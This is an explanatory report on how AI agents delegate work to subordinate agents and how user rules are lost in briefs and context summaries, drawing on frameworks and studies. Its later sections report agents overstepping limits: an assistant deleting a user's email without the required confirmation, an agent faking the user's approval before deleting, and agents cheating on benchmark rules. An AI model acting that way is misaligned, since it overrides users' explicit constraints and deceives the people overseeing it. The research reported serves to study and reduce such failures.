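# What an AI agent must pass on when it delegates, so that its subordinates read rules as intended

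## How one AI agent hands work to another

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the text in front of it, chooses an action such as opening a file or sending an email, reads the result, and repeats this until it judges the task finished. Its context is all the text it can see when it acts. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose paper *SemaClaw* describes an open-source agent framework, say that context includes the conversation so far, the results of earlier actions, anything the software has fetched from long-term memory, and the standing constraints that describe the agent's role and surroundings. A model instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. Two instances of the same model have the same training, but if a user tells one of them something, the other can't know it unless somebody passes it on.

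Many agents now split large tasks among several instances. The agent that hands out the work is the delegator, often called the orchestrator in frameworks (the software that runs agents). An instance that receives work is a subordinate, or subagent. The brief is everything the delegator writes to a subordinate for one piece of work.

The main benefit of delegating is that it keeps irrelevant information out of an agent's context. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a customer-support agent that looks up orders while diagnosing a technical fault. Each lookup adds 2,000 or more tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly past purchases and shipping records irrelevant to the fault. If a subordinate does the lookup, the support agent receives only the 50 to 100 tokens it needs. Subordinates can also work in parallel,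 each with tools and instructions suited to its task. The drawback is that a subordinate lacks some of what the delegating agent knows. Anthropic compares some chains of specialised agents to a "telephone game", in which every handoff degrades the information further.

### The sequence

Suppose a user tells an assistant "Do not contact customers until Friday", and some time later asks it to deal with the company's support backlog. The assistant decides to delegate. What usually happens next is this:

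1. The assistant writes a brief, for instance "Work through the open support tickets and resolve as many as you can."
2. The framework starts a new instance. Its context holds the brief, a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before any conversation) and perhaps a few files.
3. The subordinate runs its own loop. It opens tickets, looks up orders and drafts replies, and none of this enters the assistant's context.
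4. The subordinate writes a final report. Only the report goes back to the assistant.

*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for this kind of delegation, defines it similarly: the subordinate works in an isolated context, with a specialised prompt and a restricted list of tools, and returns its results to the main agent. The paper lists the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the frameworks that support such delegation.

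The delegating agent writes the entire brief. According to Anthropic, even when a Claude Code user picks a subordinate by name, the user's message goes to the main agent, which then writes the subordinate's task prompt. The subordinate therefore learns what the user said earlier only if the delegator includes it. The delegator can send corrections while the subordinate is working, and the subordinate treats them as normal direction, but they cannot undo actions already taken, such as sending an email. The subordinate may also omit details when it reports back. For example, it may report that the backlog is clear without mentioning whom it wrote to.

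In the handoffs that OpenAI describes for its agent-building toolkit, the new agent takes over the conversation and sees its full history, unless the developer adds a filter. With that history, it can still read rules from earlier in the conversation. The first agent has stepped aside, so the second is closer to a replacement than a subordinate.

### What the framework passes on by itself

A subordinate receives some things automatically. The table compares two frameworks, Claude Code and OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people connect to their email, calendars and messaging accounts. Both columns describe a subordinate that starts with a clean context, which OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference* calls "isolated". CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md are files in which users keep standing instructions.

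| | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| The user's conversation | Nothing | Nothing |
| System prompt | The subordinate's own, plus details such as the working directory | Shared runtime rules |
| Instruction files | Every CLAUDE.md file the main agent loads, with some exceptions | AGENTS.md only |
| Memory | None of the main agent's | No MEMORY.md or USER.md |
| Tools | The main agent's, minus a short list, and fewer again for background work | What the tool policy allows; by default no tools for messages or other sessions |
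| Permissions | Usually the main agent's | The delegator's tool restrictions and sandbox |

Whether a subordinate sees a rule therefore depends on where the user put it. If the user had written "Do not contact customers until Friday" in a CLAUDE.md file, most Claude Code subordinates would see it. But hardly anyone edits a project file for a rule that expires on Friday. People type such rules into the conversation, which a subordinate with a clean context does not receive. Saving the rule to the assistant's memory would not help, because Claude Code does not load the main agent's memory into subordinates. OpenClaw does not give them the memory or user files either.

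Claude Code's built-in agents for searching code and for planning start without the instruction file, CLAUDE.md, to keep them fast and cheap. Anthropic argues that most rules need not reach them, because the main agent still has the full file when it reads their results. It advises users to restate any rule that must reach the subordinate, such as an instruction to ignore a certain directory, when they ask for the delegation. Anthropic's argument for leaving rules out is sound for an agent that only looks things up, since the main agent can throw away a bad search result, but not for one that sends messages, since a customer may have read the email before the main agent reads the subordinate's report.

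Agents pass permissions to their subordinates much more reliably than they pass on what the user said in conversation. In OpenAI's Codex, subordinates inherit the user's sandbox policy (the limits on what the agent's software can access) and approval choices the user made during the session. In Claude Code, one line in the settings can forbid both the main agent and its subordinates from running the command that publishes code. Such a rule applies even if the main agent leaves it out of the brief.

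"Do not contact customers" is harder to turn into a setting. Blocking the email tool would also stop messages to colleagues, and the agent could still post to the public status page. Claude Code lets users attach a script that checks each action before it runs. The script could compare every address with a customer list, but somebody would have to decide whether former customers belong on it. OpenClaw's default is stricter. Ordinary subordinates get no message tools, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, though they could still reply to a customer through a help-desk system if they had access to one.

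In Claude Code, a subordinate with a clean context never gets the tool for asking the user a question. If it is unsure what a rule means, it cannot ask the person who made the rule.

Claude Code also has forks, subordinates that inherit the whole conversation and the main agent's system prompt and tools. Forks are on by default, and the main agent can start one without asking. In OpenClaw, the delegator has to request a fork, except for subordinates that belong to a thread in a chat channel, which fork by default. If the conversation is too long to copy, OpenClaw starts the subordinate without it and attaches a note. OpenClaw recommends using forks sparingly and not as a substitute for a clear brief.

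Codex may have moved further in this direction. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user found that 360 subordinates started from a long session used 2.6 times as much allowance as 352 started from a new one. Another had Codex read its own source code and reported that the newer version copies the retained conversation to subordinates by default, minus items such as the model's reasoning. These are users' findings, not official documentation, but they are reason enough not to assume that a Codex subordinate starts without any of the earlier conversation.

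A subordinate can also become a delegator. Claude Code allows three layers below the main conversation by default, and users can change the limit. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives a default of five, which is also the maximum. Results climb back one level at a time, and each agent sees only the reports of its direct subordinates. (An earlier version of OpenAI's *Subagents* set the Codex default at one layer, but OpenAI's later settings table has no entry for depth.)

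The depth of delegation matters because each layer requires another brief. When every subordinate starts with a clean context, a rule from the user's conversation reaches the third layer only if three delegators in a row write it out. As a hypothetical example, if each delegator independently remembered to do this 90% of the time, the rule would reach the third layer about 73% of the time and the fifth about 59%.

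### Two ways a rule can fail

A rule is an instruction about how to do the work, not what to produce. A user's rule can go wrong in two places during delegation.

The rule may never reach the subordinate. The brief in the sequence above doesn't mention Friday, so a subordinate with that brief and a working email tool might write to forty customers by Tuesday evening without disobeying any rule in its context. Zhu and colleagues warn of the same loss inside a single agent, when the software replaces a long history with a summary. They point out that if the summary drops a constraint from early in the session, the error is silent, later work builds on it, and nobody can recover the constraint once the original history is gone. After delegation, however, the assistant's own context may still hold the rule, so the assistant can repair the omission if it notices in time.

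A subordinate can also receive the rule but read it differently from the way the user meant it. Suppose the assistant copies the rule into the brief word for word. The subordinate might take "contact" to mean only sales calls and keep answering emails, or take it to mean any communication and withhold a warning that a customer badly needs. The assistant may have known which reading was right from remarks the user made before or after stating the rule, but it didn't include those remarks in the brief.

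Anyone can detect the first failure by reading the brief: the rule is in it or it isn't. The second leaves no trace there, since the wording is perfect. It shows up in what the subordinate does, or in how it answers when somebody asks it about a particular case. (A subordinate can also understand a rule correctly and break it anyway. That is a problem of obedience, and a clearer brief may do little for it.)

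The remedies also differ. An ambiguous rule stays ambiguous however accurately an agent repeats it, and careful definitions don't help if the agent never sends the brief.

### Where the different readings come from

The six-word example rule leaves a lot open, partly because the word "contact" is vague. Phoning a customer to sell something is clearly contact, but publishing a statement that customers will probably read is a borderline case, and the word alone doesn't settle whether it counts.

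A user may also word a rule clearly but not state its scope, meaning the people, messages and times it covers. "Customers" might mean the people with a current account or everyone who has ever bought something. The ban might apply only to messages the assistant writes, or also to those that other software sends as a result of its work. "Until Friday" could mean until midnight or until the start of the working day, in the user's time zone or the customer's.

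A rule can also have an unstated exception. The wording clearly covers the case, but the user might well not want the rule to apply. The user left the exception out because it did not come to mind or seemed too obvious to mention. Defining "contact" more precisely would not help in these cases, because it would only make it more certain that the rule forbids the action.

While working through the backlog, the subordinate could run into any of these five cases before Friday:

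- **The invoice question.** A customer has written in to ask about an invoice, and the subordinate could answer. Perhaps a reply is "contact", or perhaps the user only meant messages that the company starts.
- **The data leak.** Customer data has leaked, and the subordinate could post a notice on the public status page. The notice would address nobody in particular, but customers are the people who would read it.
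- **The satisfaction survey.** The support system can send an automatic survey when a ticket closes. No agent would write the message, though the subordinate's work would set it off.
- **The robbery.** Somebody is emptying a customer's account right now, and the subordinate could phone the customer. A phone call is contact on any reading. What remains open is whether the user would want an exception.
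- **The former customer.** The subordinate could send an offer to someone who closed their account last year. This person is not a customer today, but the offer is an attempt to make them one again.

The sorting is not exact. The invoice question could come from a vague word ("contact") or from an unstated scope, since the user didn't say which kinds of message the rule covers. The user also gave no reason for the rule, and several of the five answers depend on that reason.

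## Deciding how much context to share, or whether to delegate at all

Suppose the user says "Do not contact customers until Friday", then an hour later reads a draft reply to a customer's invoice question and tells the assistant to send it. The assistant now has good evidence that it may answer customers who write in. But nobody has stated this as a rule, so a subordinate that receives only the original instruction will have to guess whether it may reply.

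How much it has to guess depends on a choice the assistant makes before it writes any brief. The assistant can:

- keep the work and do it in its own context;
- copy the whole history to the subordinate, as a fork does;
- write a short brief with what it thinks the subordinate needs;
- write a short brief and add pointers, such as file paths, to original documents that the subordinate can open.

If the assistant keeps the work or copies the history, the agent that answers the tickets has the invoice approval in its context. With a short brief, it has the approval only if the assistant thought to mention it. With pointers, it can find the approval if it looks.

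### What a long context costs

Copying the history would be the obvious choice if it were free. But providers charge for the text a model reads, and ten subordinates that each start with a 100,000-token history have read a million tokens between them before any of them opens a ticket. (Discounts for text the model has processed recently soften this, though the Codex user who compared long and new sessions still saw a large difference.)

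A long context also makes a model somewhat worse at using what is in it, an effect that engineers call context rot. Anthropic describes the decline as gradual. Models remain highly capable, but they may find particular facts less precisely and reason less well across distant parts of the text. One cause is that most training texts are short, so models get less training on long ones. A subordinate with the full history has both the Friday rule and the invoice approval, but it may make less use of them than if a short brief stated them in two plain sentences. An assistant that keeps the work has the same problem, because each order it looks up adds to its own context.

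### Cognition's argument for sharing everything

The best-known case against short briefs is "Don't Build Multi-Agents", a June 2025 post by Walden Yan, co-founder of Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the post, Yan proposed two principles. The first is that agents should share their full traces, the record of everything they have read and done, and not just individual messages. The second is that every action carries implicit decisions, so agents that can't see each other's work will make conflicting decisions. Yan would rule out by default any design that violates either principle.

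His example is a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The main agent gives one subordinate the background and another the bird. The first builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game, and the main agent has to combine the two.

Yan argues that copying the user's original request into both briefs is not enough, because a real task rarely consists of one request. By the time the agent delegates, it has had a long exchange with the user, and that history affects what each subtask means. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), jxnl.co's write-up of a session with Yan, includes the files the agent examined, the questions it asked and the answers it got in the context to pass on. The invoice approval is one such detail, and the assistant could leave it out even if it copied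 the Friday rule perfectly.

Yan doesn't think copying everything is enough, either, because subordinates that work in parallel still can't see each other's choices. One of two forks with identical histories could switch off the satisfaction survey while the other lets it go out to half the customers. He therefore prefers a single agent that works through the task in sequence. For tasks too long for one context, Cognition trained a separate model to compress the history, which brings back the risk of losing a detail.

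Cognition has since changed part of its position. *Devin can now Manage Devins* (Cognition, March 2026) announced that Devin could split large tasks among other Devins, each with a "clean slate", because focus suffers when one session accumulates too much context. The coordinating Devin can read its subordinates' full traces and message them while they work. A month later, Cognition (2026) wrote that "the landscape is different" and pointed to a new article by Yan, "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working".

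Cognition's new position keeps more of its old one than the article's title suggests. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a summary of the article, Cognition still advises sharing as much context as possible, and has found that extra agents work best when they contribute intelligence and leave the writing to one agent. For example, when a smaller model consults a larger one, Cognition gives the larger model a copy of the full context.

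Cognition's code reviewer is a deliberate exception. It sees only the changed code, without the conversation behind it, and finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes. Cognition classes about 58% of these bugs as severe. Cognition credits the short context and the absence of the user's instructions, which leaves the reviewer free to question an insecure design that the user asked for. Without a matching count for a reviewer that shares Devin's context, it's hard to say how much withholding the context helps. Because the reviewer lacks the user's instructions, it may also recommend things the user has ruled out, so Devin, which has the instructions, filters the findings before acting on them. A subordinate that only gives advice can work without the user's rules, as long as an agent that has them decides what to do with the advice.

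### The argument for isolation

The day after Yan's original post, Anthropic took the opposite position in a description of its own research system. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes much of the description. A lead agent plans the research, then starts several subordinates that search in parallel, each in its own context, and return condensed findings. Each subordinate's brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

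On Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subordinates outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system with subordinates found the answers by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

Part of that gain may come from using more tokens. Anthropic says that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many, so the subordinates' side of the comparison probably had far more to work with. Still, it makes sense that short briefs did well here. Finding one company's directors takes almost no knowledge of what the user said earlier, and the subordinate looking up Apple's board doesn't need to agree on anything with the one looking up Nvidia's. LangChain's *How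 and when to build multi-agent systems* says that agents can divide up reading much more easily than writing, because conflicting decisions do more harm when several agents write. Anthropic and Cognition therefore disagree less than it first appears, since Anthropic was describing research and Cognition was describing building software.

Another argument for isolation is that it protects the delegator. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, describes a Claude Code session in which four subordinates were reworking parts of one codebase. Twice, when the main agent suggested checking on them, its tool fetched a subordinate's entire raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long. Garg argues that the lasting harm was to the main agent's working memory, because the transcripts stayed in its context for every later turn. In his view, subordinates are useful mainly because they keep file reads,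 failed attempts and other noise away from the one agent that remembers why the user made each decision.

Garg acknowledges that his evidence is limited. It comes from one incident, he had no count of tokens per call, and the claim that the transcripts used more tokens than anything else came from the agent's assessment of its own mistake. His argument is also mainly about what the subordinate returns. A fork that has read the whole conversation can still return a three-line report, which keeps the main agent's context just as clean. Someone could therefore accept everything Garg says about working memory and still give subordinates the full history.

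Two of the four subordinates had to learn the same architecture and testing conventions before they could start, so Garg concludes that tasks needing the same understanding should stay together. He calls this "cognitive locality". The same should hold for rules. If two pieces of work depend on the same unwritten understanding of "contact", one agent should do both. The delegator then has to convey that understanding only once, and there won't be two versions of it.

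The session also showed the need for a rule that no user would think to state. While others were still editing files in the codebase, one subordinate ran a command that temporarily sets aside all unsaved changes there. Nothing broke, but the command was dangerous only because the main agent had delegated. Copying the user's conversation would not have helped, since the danger didn't exist when the user was typing.

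### Pointing to the originals

Later, Garg discovered that his subordinates weren't following the skills he had activated in the main session (a skill is a set of instructions for one kind of work, which an agent loads when it needs them). He had the main agent name the relevant skills and tell the subordinate which file to load, instead of pasting the skills into each brief. The delegator then writes only a line of text. The full document takes up space in the subordinate's context only if the subordinate opens it, and it then reads the original wording.

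The same idea appears in systems that manage a single agent's memory. According to *Manus Context Engineering*, the agent Manus drops material from its context only if it keeps a path or web address where it can find that material again. The system in *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) goes further and stores every message of a session word for word. The main agent works from summaries labelled with identifiers, and only subordinates can expand an identifier into the original messages, which keeps the main agent's context from filling up.

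With a store like that, the assistant could point its subordinate to the part of the conversation where the user approved the invoice reply. Without one, pointers work only for rules that somebody has put in a file. The pointer should also lead to enough of the conversation to show what the user meant. Ehrlich and Blackman criticise search systems that return isolated fragments, because the fragments omit who said something, what they were answering and what was decided afterwards. For example, a subordinate that found only "yes, send it" would learn nothing about customers.

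A pointer also doesn't ensure that anyone follows it. Ehrlich and Blackman acknowledge that they can't guarantee the agent will retrieve what it needs. A subordinate facing the invoice question might well look up what the user meant by "contact". With the satisfaction survey it probably wouldn't, because closing a ticket doesn't seem like contacting anyone. Pointers help with doubts the subordinate already has, so if a rule matters for an action that looks innocent, the brief itself should mention it.

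### When the delegator should keep the work

By October 2026, Anthropic was advising many of its business customers to use fewer subordinates. Its *Building agents* (2026) recommends moving routers (agents that only decide where a request goes), planners and subject specialists back into the main agent, which loads skills as it needs them. In Anthropic's comparisons across several companies' systems, a single agent with skills frequently beat both a design with subordinates and a design with one enormous prompt, often while running faster and costing less.

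One company had a customer-facing agent with a dozen specialist subordinates, and found it hard to keep the experience consistent with its brand. Companies can write style guides, but much of what makes a reply sound right depends on unwritten rules and judgement, which twelve separate prompts will each capture slightly differently.

The evidence is thin, however. Anthropic doesn't name the companies, and it writes "frequently" and "often" instead of giving numbers. A team that advises customers with troubled systems will also see more designs with too many subordinates than designs that work well. These customers were choosing a fixed structure for a product, whereas the assistant with the support backlog decides anew for each task. Anthropic still recommends subordinates when a single agent's performance measurably declines because its context is too full, when tasks should run in parallel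 in disposable contexts, and when one agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions.

### An experiment on what gets through

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison in which models were asked for simple facts: the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, countries' growth rates and the launch years of products. Each question covered up to five independent items, which made it easy to split. Half of the conditions used facts from before the models' training ended, which a model might remember, and the other half used later facts, which it had to look up.

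Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen3 model) each worked in four set-ups. In one, the model had no tools, and in another, a single agent searched the web itself. In the two delegated set-ups, a delegator without web access wrote a brief for each item it handed over and received only the subordinate's final answer. Under forced delegation it had to hand over every item, and under optional delegation it could answer from memory. The table gives average accuracy.

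| Set-up | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

On average, delegation lowered scores only slightly when the delegator was likely to know the subject already, and by around ten percentage points when it wasn't. Results varied widely between models and subjects. Under forced delegation, GPT-5's score on recent growth rates fell from 0.89 to 0.35, while Claude's rose slightly on the same questions and Qwen's rose 25 points on new products. Forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 of the 32 combinations of model, subject and period, and better in 10, even though the delegated set-ups could run up to twice as many searches in total.

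Delegators mostly went wrong by adding details to the brief. GPT-5 was asked when *The Night We Met* came out, meaning the 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. It told its subordinate to find the release year of the Lord Huron song of that name. The subordinate correctly gave the song's year, 2015, which was the wrong answer for the user. When GPT-5 was forced to delegate and specified what kind of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% for new ones. Single agents also guess wrongly, but they still have the user's question when they read the search results.

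When reporting back, subordinates left out the difficulties they had met. If a website refused access, the delegator often didn't learn of it and sent another subordinate to the same site. On items where sites refused access, single agents answered correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 54% when delegation was forced and 52% when it was optional. Delegators also sometimes rejected good answers. One received the correct year for a novel, 2016, but replaced it with 2022, which it had misremembered.

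When models were forced to delegate, telling subordinates to report inaccessible pages raised GPT-5's score on recent growth rates slightly, from 0.35 to 0.44, but gpt-oss-120b's score fell from 0.73 to 0.64 with the same instruction.

Stojanovska and colleagues tested facts, not rules, and all four models date from 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. The questions also fit easily in one context, so delegation had little to offer, whereas Anthropic's board-member task was far bigger. Even so, the song example should concern anyone who briefs a subordinate about rules. A delegator could just as easily turn "Do not contact customers" into "Do not send marketing emails", believing this was helpful, and the subordinate could not tell that the user had said something else.

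### Choosing among the four

What separates the successes from the failures is how much the work depends on things that nobody has written down. ai.engineer's *Multi-agent systems* suggests deciding where to divide a task by inspecting, among other things, the assumptions the parts share and what each agent may write. For rules, the assistant can do this in four steps:

1. List the choices the subordinate will face in which the user might object to the outcome. Looking up an order involves hardly any. Replying to an angry customer involves many.
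2. For each choice, find what settles it. It may be a rule the assistant can state in a sentence, a document, or an understanding built up over the conversation, like the one about invoice replies. The last kind is an unwritten rule.
3. If there are no unwritten rules, or only one or two that the assistant can put into words, write a short brief. If the answers are in documents, add pointers to them.
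4. If the work depends on more unwritten rules than that, keep it. Copy the history only when the work is too bulky for the assistant's own context or has to run in parallel, and then don't let several copies make decisions that must agree.

Neither Cognition nor Anthropic has published a measurement of how many unwritten rules a brief can carry, so "one or two" is a judgement. An agent may also undercount them, because it may not notice that it is relying on an understanding it absorbed from a long conversation. Yan similarly says that working well with a colleague means keeping track of what the colleague doesn't know, and he thinks models are still poor at this. When the assistant is unsure, it should assume that there are more unwritten rules than it has noticed, especially if the subordinate could do something irreversible.

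The assistant can split the support backlog between itself and its subordinates. Subordinates with short briefs can look up orders and diagnose faults, since the Friday rule hardly affects those tasks. They can also draft replies, provided they have no way to send them or close tickets. The assistant, which saw the user approve the invoice reply, then decides which drafts go out before Friday.

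## What gets lost when work is summarised or handed over

Few researchers have measured what delegators leave out of their briefs. Far more have studied compaction, in which software replaces an agent's long context with a shorter one, usually a summary that a model writes. Summaries and briefs are similar enough for the compaction results to be useful, but they differ in ways that matter for rules.

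### A field name that never reached the coder

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can build AI agents for businesses. The model interviews a simulated business user, then designs, codes and submits an agent, which the benchmark runs on new data. In the paper's own framework, a delegator conducts the interview and hands the coding to a subordinate. The subordinate can open files in a shared workspace, but otherwise sees only what the delegator writes in two free-text boxes, one for the task and one for context. The delegator is told to "include relevant context" but isn't required to copy anything word for word.

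The delegator knows the exact format in which documents will arrive. Each attachment has three labelled fields, and the one called "file_data" contains the document. Code that looks under any other name won't find the document. It is easy to count how often this detail is lost by checking whether the name appears in the finished code.

When a build got the format wrong, the researchers traced the missing name back and sorted the failure into one of three kinds:

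- a handoff loss, if the delegator had the name but none of its messages to subordinates contained it;
- an elicitation gap, if the delegator never obtained the name in the first place;
- an implementation error, if the delegator passed the name on and the subordinate still got it wrong.

In all three cases, the business user sees an agent that doesn't work, but a better brief fixes only the problem caused by losing information in the handoff.

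The audit covered 292 builds by seven models and found handoff losses in 29 of them, or 9.9%. All 29 concerned "file_data". This loss could occur only in the three of seven tasks that involve attachments, and the rate among builds for those tasks was 23%. The audit also found 25 failures in the fields that the finished agent has to return. Of these, 19 were elicitation gaps, 6 were implementation errors, and none were handoff losses.

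In one build, Claude Opus 4.8 told its subordinate that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The subordinate had to guess the field name, so it wrote code that tried "content", "data" and "b64". The finished agent, which was supposed to check contracts for policy violations, never saw a contract. On that task, builds that lost information in a handoff scored 0.18 on average, and the others scored 0.44.

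The compliance review task accounted for 24 of the 29 losses. Its specification has no section on attachment formats. The specification for the customer calls task includes an instruction to decode "file_data" to read the transcript, and only one build in 42 lost the name on that task. Delegators seem to pass on a detail more reliably when their own instructions make its use obvious.

Stronger models generally lost the name less often. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it in their 18 attachment builds each, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost it in 4, Sonnet 4.6 in 6, Haiku 4.5 in 7 and GPT-OSS-120B in 8. The pattern wasn't strict, since Kimi K3 scored below Opus 4.8 on the benchmark as a whole. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that weaker models lose track of details over a long task. When Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 worked in their makers' own coding tools, where the agent that reads the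 format also writes the code, they never failed to read an attachment.

The 9.9% is a lower bound, because the audit looks only for literal field names and counts a name that the delegator sent too late as an implementation error. Delegators can also leave out domain rules and things the business user said, which no script can search for. Srivastava and colleagues think such omissions occurred, because Opus 5 never lost the field name but still scored lower in their delegated set-up (55.7%) than in Claude Code (59.1%). However, Opus 5 scored only 51.7% when it worked without delegation and without the instructions to test and improve its work, so these scores are weak evidence of further losses. The researchers plan to give subordinates the format as a file, an approach similar to Garg's pointers to skill files.

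A missing field name breaks the product, so somebody will probably notice it. If the assistant leaves "Do not contact customers until Friday" out of a brief, the omission is harder to notice because nothing breaks and the subordinate may even close tickets faster.

### Which instructions a summary drops

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines 44 real coding sessions that had undergone compaction. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied when compaction occurred, then checked whether the next summary stated or clearly implied each one.

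| Kind of instruction | Example | Share the summaries lost |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Add this element to the page | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Don't touch this file | 36.8% |
| All 269 constraints | | 19% |

The summaries lost instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The groups are small (35.9% is 14 process instructions out of 39), and the overall loss was 24.5% when a second model, from another company, did the judging. The two worst-preserved kinds also swapped places under that model, but both still fared much worse than feature requirements. The Friday rule would be a scope exclusion, which is an instruction about what to leave alone.

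The researchers also tracked three rules through much longer runs. In ProgramBench, an agent receives a program that it can run but not read, and has to write its own version. It must not copy the given program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The agent reads these rules once, at the start. After a compaction, it still has them only if its summary repeats them.

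The number of rules lost varied widely by model. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, and dropped all three in 80% of summaries. GPT-5.4 dropped an average of 1.76. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 and never lost all three. The models had been explicitly prompted to include "constraints, or preferences that should persist" in the summary.

The losses were also larger later in a run. The first summary lacked 0.92 rules on average, the tenth 1.93, the fifteenth 2.41 and the thirtieth 2.65. Salle and colleagues explain that each summary draws on the previous one, so a rule that is dropped stays lost. That is surely part of the reason, but the mix of models probably matters too. At the lowest compaction threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted its context about 28 times per run and Opus 4.6 about five times. By the fifteenth summary, most of the remaining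 runs must have come from the models whose summaries lose the most rules.

None of this showed up in the scores. Two models had million-token context windows and enough compactions to judge, and compacting earlier and more often did not measurably change their task scores.

### From a lost rule to a broken one

A lost rule does harm only if the agent then does what the rule forbids. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this for what they call side constraints, which are a user's rules that limit how the agent may reach a goal without changing the goal, and that stay in force over later steps. The Friday rule is a side constraint.

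Their inbox experiment recreates an incident reported by Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she said her OpenClaw assistant had started deleting her email although she had told it to confirm before acting. The deletions reportedly began after her large inbox triggered a compaction. The researchers gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails. They asked it to suggest deletions but told it "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a scripted user message told the agent to carry on, but no message approved a deletion.

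Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30. When the first message after compaction repeated the rule, it deleted emails in 13.

The agent deleted emails in 37% of the sessions where the summary had lost the rule (28 of 75) and 8% of those where the summary had kept it (2 of 25). This is a big difference, but the 100 sessions came from just 20 summaries, each continued five times, so the 8% is based on about five summaries.

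Some of the 13 failures were plain disobedience. In one session, the agent wrote text that looked like the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

Salle and colleagues looked for the same link in their own data and found much less evidence of it. They say in the main text that cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why it started. Their appendix supports this for Opus 4.6, which broke a rule before the first compaction in 10 of its 12 violating runs, but not for GPT-5.4 (1 of 11) or GPT-5.3-Codex (0 of 10). Those two mostly cheated after a summary had dropped the rule, but their summaries nearly always dropped rules, so the timing is only weak evidence that losing the rule caused the cheating.

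A more careful comparison excluded every run that had cheated before its first compaction. Between one compaction and the next, agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept. Among constraints that came up again in the real coding sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 that had been dropped and 26 of the 137 that had been kept. In both cases agents broke dropped rules more often, as one would expect, but both differences could easily be chance.

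The two studies probably had different results because some tasks are more likely than others to lead an agent to break a rule it has forgotten. If an agent cleaning out an inbox forgets that it was told to wait, it will start deleting, because that is the obvious next step. An agent writing a file manager can forget that the internet is off limits and still work for hours with no reason to go online. Resolving support tickets is much more like cleaning out the inbox, since the obvious next step is to write to a customer.

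### Measuring how much of a rule's effect survives

Checking whether a rule is still in the text measures retention, but not compliance, which is whether the model obeys the rule. To connect the two, Wang and colleagues placed a rule at the start of a long conversation, compacted the conversation, and asked the model to choose between two responses, one of which broke the rule.

A model that has never heard of the rule will pick the right response about half the time, so the raw score makes the summary look better than it is. The researchers correct for this with a measure called effective retention:

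effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the rule) ÷ (best possible compliance − compliance without the rule)

"Best possible" means that the researchers repeated the rule after the summary, right before the question. When gpt-oss-120b summarised conversations full of tool use with Anthropic's standard compaction prompt, the model complied 58.5% of the time, compared with 46.1% when it had never seen the rule and 98.3% when the rule came right before the question. The summary therefore preserved (58.5 − 46.1) ÷ (98.3 − 46.1) = 12.4 ÷ 52.2, or about 24%, of the effect that the rule could have had.

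The researchers also tested the full conversation, with the rule in its original place and no compaction. Compliance was only 65.1%, which by the same formula means 36% of the rule's effect remained. So for this model, most of the effect was lost before any summarising, because the rule was 100,000 tokens back. Newer and larger models may well do better, but a delegator that copies its whole history to a subordinate shouldn't assume that a rule from the beginning will still have much effect.

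### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

The methods that Wang and colleagues tested retained 17% of side constraints on average, while the summaries in the real coding sessions retained 81%. Both figures are believable because the two measurements differ in almost every way.

The 17% is an average over eight methods and three kinds of conversation, including coding sessions from Claude Code. Retention varied most with the summariser. Small and medium-sized open-weight models retained about 9%, and GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model in the test, retained about 50%. Two of the methods didn't use a language model to write a summary, and both retained practically nothing. One kept the last five turns, and the other deleted words that a small classifier marked as dispensable.

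The conversations were also harder to summarise than a typical coding session, which usually sticks to one project and has user constraints that tend to be about that project. To reach 100,000 tokens, the researchers joined many separate conversations, about 128 for each ordinary chat. The rule usually appeared once, at the very start, and had nothing to do with most of what followed. The models then shrank all this about 182-fold, to a few hundred tokens.

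Finally, the 81% figure includes feature requirements, which the 17% figure mostly leaves out. Summaries rarely lose these requirements, and they made up more than a third of the 269 constraints. For process instructions and scope exclusions alone, retention was about 64%.

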